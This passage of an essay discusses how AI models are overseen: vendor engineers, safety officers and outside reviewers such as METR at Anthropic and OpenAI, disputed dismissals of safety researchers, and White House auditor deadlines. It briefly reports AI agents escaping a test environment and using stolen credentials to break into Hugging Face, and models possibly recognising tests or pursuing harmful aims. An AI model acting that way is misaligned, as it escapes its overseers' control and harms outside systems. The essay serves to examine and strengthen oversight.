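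That last incentive works only for faults that customers notice. If an assistant invents a client's account number, someone will soon complain, but if a sepsis model misses patients whom doctors also miss, the hospital may never connect the deaths with the model, in which case the vendor loses nothing. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent an engineer from mentioning another customer's problems.

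A customer can use the vendor's knowledge without relying on the vendor's judgement. The contract could require the vendor's engineer to disclose known faults and planned updates, while an employee of the customer runs the final tests and decides whether to approve the model. That employee also needs to learn enough to keep testing after the engineer leaves. Of the banks' three conditions, the engineer then supplies expertise, and the employee supplies independence and, if senior enough, standing. Nobody appears to have measured whether customers with a vendor's engineer on site catch more of a model's errors. A vendor with hundreds of customers could find out by assigning engineers at random.

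### Safety officers at AI companies

Customers can't learn about limits that the developer hasn't found or won't disclose. A developer's main decisions are whether to train a model, whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on models, so even a bank's reviewers have little official support when they ask a developer how it made those decisions.

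The senior person for this work at Anthropic is the responsible scaling officer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a company founder. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some directors. A founder has the expertise and standing to tell a chief executive to wait, but independence is harder because a founder normally owns a large stake in the company, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

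Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed the evidence on a model's dangers and the safeguards against them, then made a recommendation. Executives could accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review their decision, and the board could reverse it. The advisers could not block anything themselves, so their influence depended on whether the directors heard about a rejected recommendation in time.

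Directors also need reports they can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends about 60 pages on the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Its headings grade claims with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which readers often misread. The report does list limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. This review might catch mistakes cheaply, but a board should not count it as an independent opinion.

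### An outside reviewer at Anthropic

Anthropic also lets METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Bank regulators once judged reviews by whether they led to changes, and by that test this was a good sign.

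The August report raised a harder problem because its public and private versions differed. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under Anthropic's policy, the company crosses a threshold when it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

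According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

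The public wording, "not yet", therefore understated how close the company might be to its own threshold and gave no sign that the true figure might already be above two. If an estimate just below two is very uncertain, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true figure is above two is a little under one half. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance but not eliminate it.

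METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's main conclusion therefore held up, but its description of how far the models were from that threshold was flawed. The private version of Anthropic's report stated the uncertainty frankly, but customers, investors and most officials had only the public version.

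METR published a longer assessment on the same day, 5 November. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

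Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and may learn nothing useful from the experiment. An intermediary should be ready to explain the difference between 12 and two, because executives who buy AI also hear about productivity from staff surveys.

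Some of METR's qualifications disappeared as the finding spread. The opening line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits METR's range and its restriction to well-specified tasks.

In a securities filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened this decision, but Anthropic was also seeing results from newer models, so the timing doesn't prove that the review changed it.

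### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access between 12 August and 29 October. This included training measurements, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

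The terms for publishing had improved since an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole text, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November work, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed.

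Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

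METR has plenty of expertise and controls its own conclusions, but Anthropic decides what evidence METR sees and whether to invite it back. METR can't stop a release, so its influence comes mostly from publicity, which is less effective when the company can redact the most persuasive evidence. Information that would help a competitor can still be shared with directors or the government. An outside reviewer could give a full report to an independent board committee and publish a redacted one. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full assessment.

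Nobody has measured whether outside reviews of this kind make AI development safer. The worst outcomes are rare and there are only a few leading developers, so comparing accident rates would show very little for years. It would be easier to count how often a review changed a report, a safeguard or a release date.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in METR last summer, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

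OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not give specifics or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

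The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

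Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three deny leaking information to the press about a model design that was supposedly harder to monitor.

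Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An AI company has real secrets, and a well-meaning employee can share too much with an evaluator. The accounts may also overlap. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so someone could have broken the rules as an executive understood them while believing they were following them.

That is a good reason to write the rules down before an incident. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asks the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. A company could list what its contact may share freely, what needs approval and who gives it. The contact could then cite these rules to refuse an improper request from an evaluator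 or an improper instruction from a manager.

The case also shows a weakness in the contact's position. The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, but only after they had lost their jobs. European banking law requires the directors who supervise management to approve the removal of a bank's head of risk. An AI company could similarly protect the few employees who deal with outside reviewers by having a board committee examine the evidence before any of them is dismissed. This would not protect someone who had leaked secrets, but it would give colleagues some assurance that the charge was genuine.

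Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made the remaining staff afraid to speak. OpenAI could check by comparing how many safety concerns employees raised, and how many they took to outside experts, in the months before and after October. A fall in either number could also mean that there was less to worry about.

### The White House deadlines

On 3 December the White House announced dates for commitments that six companies had made in a voluntary accord in September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each agreed to do:

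| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for these controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

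The arrangement has the right parts: people who know the models, an outsider, and a route to the directors. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

The timetable also looks tight for a serious audit. METR's work at Anthropic took about 11 weeks and covered one subject. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee meets. The directors would probably have to review compliance without the auditor's full findings, unless the company had started early or chosen a narrow question. Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage because METR has already worked with both. One team doing six 11-week assessments in turn would need about 66 weeks, and most of the models would be out of date by then.

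The commitments in Stan's list don't specify whether executives or directors choose the auditor. Since 2002, US law has made a board committee responsible for hiring and overseeing a listed company's financial auditor, because managers might prefer a lenient one. AI companies could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law. The auditor would also need the right to see evidence and to report disagreements with management. Otherwise, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and showing them very little.

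The internal teams may add less than they seem to, because all six companies probably have staff doing some of this work already. The teams' influence will depend on whether they can delay a model and on who can dismiss them. Other engineers may also become less careful once a team is responsible for safety, as some researchers suspect happened in banks that appointed risk officers.

The accord is aimed mainly at models that escape control. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House describes controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls would cover something like the Hugging Face break-in, but they would not establish how many sepsis cases a hospital's model misses or whether a bank's model gives sound credit advice. A buyer's chief AI officer would still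 have to test the model on the organisation's own cases to find that out.
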